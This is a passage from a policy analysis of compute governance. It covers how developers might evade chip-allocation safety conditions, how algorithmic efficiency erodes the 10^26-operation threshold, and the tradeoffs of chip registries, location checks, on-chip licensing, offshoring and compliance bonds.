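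An American developer would still find smuggling much harder than Chinese buyers do. Selling restricted chips isn't illegal inside China, and the smuggled chips went to many customers over two years. A frontier developer needs tens of thousands of matching chips in one place, with a power contract, the manufacturer's technical support and hundreds of employees who might report the smuggling. The bigger danger is that a cloud company could get priority by naming a careful tenant and later rent the chips to a careless one without moving them.

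### Split workloads and false labels

A developer can split a large job among several providers so that none of them sees all of it. The customer checks described earlier could exempt anyone renting less than about 14 million H100-hours. At 40 percent utilization with 16-bit numbers, a run of 10^26 operations takes about 69 million H100-hours, so six rentals could each stay under the limit.

Splitting a training run across distant sites used to be hard, because the chips have to exchange results constantly. Distance is less of an obstacle in reinforcement learning, since separate sites can generate attempts at a task and send back only the results. The simplest remedy is for providers to report each large customer's hours to one office, which can add them up. This would work as long as the developer rented in its own name, which the smuggling cases give reason to doubt.

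False labels, by contrast, reduce the delay that comes with accepting the condition. Suppose the condition reserves 10 percent of research compute for safety, and the developer secretly uses 6 of those 10 percentage points for capability research. Dean and Larsen expect an error of about that size even from strong auditing. The delay falls from 1.0 month to less than 0.4, so the developer is more likely to accept the condition, but less than half of the promised safety research takes place. A high acceptance rate could therefore mean that compliance is easy to fake.

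### Better algorithms and aging thresholds

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, found that the number of operations needed to train an image-recognition program to match AlexNet, the best-known one of 2012, fell by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019. Efficiency doubled every 16 months, which is about 1.7-fold growth a year.

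The gains since then look much faster. Ho and colleagues put them at about sixfold a year, meaning a given score takes about a sixth as much compute after 12 months. A forum essay, *What's going on with AI progress and trends* (2025), guesses at about 4.5-fold overall and somewhat under threefold for predicting text alone. The sixfold figure combines all of a model's abilities into one number, so it could be far off for any particular dangerous ability.

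The table shows how much compute a developer would need to match a model that took 10^26 operations when the government set its threshold.

| Efficiency gain per year | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | Time to fall tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7-fold | 5.9 × 10^25 | 3.5 × 10^25 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 4.4 years |
| 3-fold | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 2.1 years |
| 4.5-fold | 2.2 × 10^25 | 4.9 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 1.5 years |
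| 6-fold | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 1.3 years |

At the sixfold rate, a model that took 100 days to train on 30,000 H100s could be trained in the same time on about 830 H100s two years later. The rent would fall from $216 million to $6 million, which a small startup could raise.

The 10^26 threshold already misses some frontier models. On December 4, 2026, Kaplan disclosed that Anthropic had used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish added that, because of the threshold, the rules did not cover an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

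Since June, Anthropic has recommended lowering the threshold to 10^25. McCandlish expects this to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company believes it trains more efficiently. That makes the proposal look less self-serving, although it would also cover smaller competitors. At the sixfold rate, the change would offset only about 15 months of progress.

On the forum LessWrong, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) called the disclosure "really bad news" for international agreements that rely on verifying compute. Vladimir Nesov replied that the word "most" leaves room for Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, to have used more than 10^26. Nesov guessed that matching the first version of Fable would take about 10^26 even with the newest methods. If so, the threshold still roughly fits the best models, though it is failing for models that are merely good.

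Better algorithms also let a developer make up for missing chips. At the sixfold rate, a developer that lost 30 percent of its compute could still train its planned model, about two and a half months late. An allocator trying to keep a dangerous ability from a careless developer would therefore gain little time. The incentive to comply holds up better because rivals benefit from better algorithms too, so a developer with 30 percent less compute than its rivals stays behind them.

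There is also a good case that compute will keep its value. Developers need chips to run the experiments that lead to better algorithms, and Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Some algorithms also help more at larger scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* discusses experiments on the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. With about 10^15 operations of training, switching to the Transformer from an older design helped as much as giving the older design six times the compute. With 10^17 operations, it helped as much as 28 times the compute, and the researchers extrapolated to 91 times at the scale of the original 2017 Transformer. A developer short of chips may therefore gain less from each new algorithm.

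For these reasons, a priority rule should not depend on the size of a single training run. An allocator hands out accelerators, so it could apply the condition to any developer that holds or rents more than a set number. A rule based on total compute would have the opposite problem to one based on operations, because it would cover more companies as they bought more chips, including companies that posed little danger. The allocator would have to raise the limit from time to time.

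### Registries, location checks and licenses in the chip

Inspectors in the Super Micro case allegedly saw servers that couldn't run. A chip registry could prevent that trick by requiring each sampled chip to perform a short calculation and prove its identity, instead of just showing its serial number. Recent Nvidia accelerators contain secret keys that can prove their identity. If 5 percent of the chips at a site were missing or fake, a random sample of 60 would include at least one of them about 95 percent of the time.

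Such a registry would record who owned each chip, where it was and who was renting it. If this cost $20 a chip, an invented but plausible figure, it would add less than a thousandth to the price of a $30,000 accelerator. The registry would make naming a false tenant risky for a cloud company, though it couldn't show what a chip was doing. Its biggest gap would be chips that companies bought before it opened.

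Location checks would make it harder to move a chip secretly. A trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply. Signals travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond in optical fiber, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within 1,000 kilometers of the server. Real networks are slower, so this distance is only an upper limit. Timing replies from a server in Singapore could show that a chip isn't in Beijing, but probably couldn't show whether it is in Singapore or neighboring Malaysia.

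This would be useful for export controls but much less useful for a domestic safety condition, because a data center in Texas can switch its chips from a careful tenant to a careless one without moving them.

On-chip licensing would strengthen the incentive most. Each chip would need a new digital license every few months and would slow down without one, so an allocator could put pressure on a developer through chips it had already delivered. In the earlier example, the share of compute at risk could rise from 30 percent to nearly 100 percent, and very few developers would then refuse a condition.

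The same power makes on-chip licensing dangerous. A thief who stole the allocator's signing key could unlock every chip, and a failure in the licensing system could slow thousands of data centers at once. A government could also use the system to switch off the chips of a company it disliked.

| Measure | Readiness | Cost | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registry with working checks | Could start within a year | Low: records and inspectors | Older chips; what a chip is doing |
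| Location checks | Parts exist; wide use might take a year or two | Low to moderate: trusted servers and secure software | Older or offline chips; changes of tenant |
| On-chip licensing | Probably several years, because it needs new chip designs | High: redesign, security and the risk of outages | All chips without the feature |

These ratings are rough judgments, since nobody has run any of the three at this scale. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2024) lists verifying chip locations and workloads, making hardware tamper-resistant and enforcing limits on use among the unsolved problems. It calls many of the tools it discusses "hypothetical and speculative", and warns that governments could use hardware monitoring to spy on legitimate users.

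A new chip feature could spread quickly once it is ready. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. If that growth continued and every new chip had the feature, two years of sales would make up 84 percent of all the AI computing power ever sold. A registry is the sensible place to start because it is cheap and the other two measures would need one.

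### Whether training would move abroad

A developer that is denied chips in the United States might train its model in another country. Its staff wouldn't have to move, since they could control a foreign cluster from California. The November 2026 export rule that Johnson describes targets this kind of remote training by companies from embargoed countries. No one seems to have measured how much training any such rule has moved.

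Whether a developer can evade a refusal by moving abroad depends on who refuses it. If American cloud providers refuse, it can rent from a foreign one. If Nvidia and the other chip designers refuse to supply any cluster the developer uses, moving abroad helps it much less, because foreign clouds mostly run on the same companies' chips. The allocator would then need foreign clouds to disclose their tenants, and could make disclosure a condition of their chip purchases.

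Building a new site abroad would take years, so no developer would start one to avoid a single month's delay. It would be more likely to rent existing foreign capacity, which is also scarce. But a developer that expected a permanent condition to delay every project by a month might well put its next big site overseas.

China would be an unlikely refuge. If smuggled chips made up a third of its compute in 2025 and buyers paid up to double for them, Chinese companies had few good chips to spare. Rich countries with plenty of energy and friendly relations with Washington, such as the Gulf states, are more plausible refuges. The US could respond by adding safety conditions to their chip licenses, but this would leave it with less influence over them on other issues.

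Foreign developers could also catch up while American ones complied. Gan's 12-month limit on delays is based on the AI Futures Project's judgment that a rival would need about a year to close the gap. A condition that delayed American developers by one month would use up a twelfth of that lead. Several such conditions in every project could use up much more, so an allocator has to consider their combined delay as well as each one separately.

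### When the shortage ends

The threat of losing priority weakens gradually as supply improves. In the example at the start of this section, the developer refuses the condition once it can replace two thirds of the chips it would lose. That could happen while other buyers are still waiting for chips. A condition that took 3 percent of research compute instead of 10 would last longer, because the developer would keep complying until it could replace 90 percent of those chips.

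Nobody knows when supply will catch up with demand. In May 2026, demand for tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write, seemed to be growing much faster than supply, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. Small differences in growth rates can greatly change when the shortage ends. Suppose suppliers can fill 88 percent of demand today, and supply grows 2.5-fold a year. If demand doubles each year, the shortage ends in about seven months. If demand grows 2.4-fold a year, it lasts about three years, and if demand grows as fast as supply, it never ends.

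A developer that expects plenty of chips next year may refuse the safety condition and wait, particularly if it can use older accelerators in the meantime. Older chips get cheaper as other companies replace them. The threat of losing priority could therefore become much weaker as soon as buyers believe the shortage is ending.

An allocator could ask for a bond while chips are still scarce, to give developers some reason to comply after chips become plentiful. A developer buying 30,000 accelerators at $30,000 each would pay $900 million. It could deposit another 5 percent, or $45 million, and lose the deposit if it broke the safety condition within three years. But $45 million is little to a company that spends billions on compute, and a larger bond could shut out smaller developers. A permanent duty to test models or protect their weights would need a law that applied whether or not chips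 were scarce.
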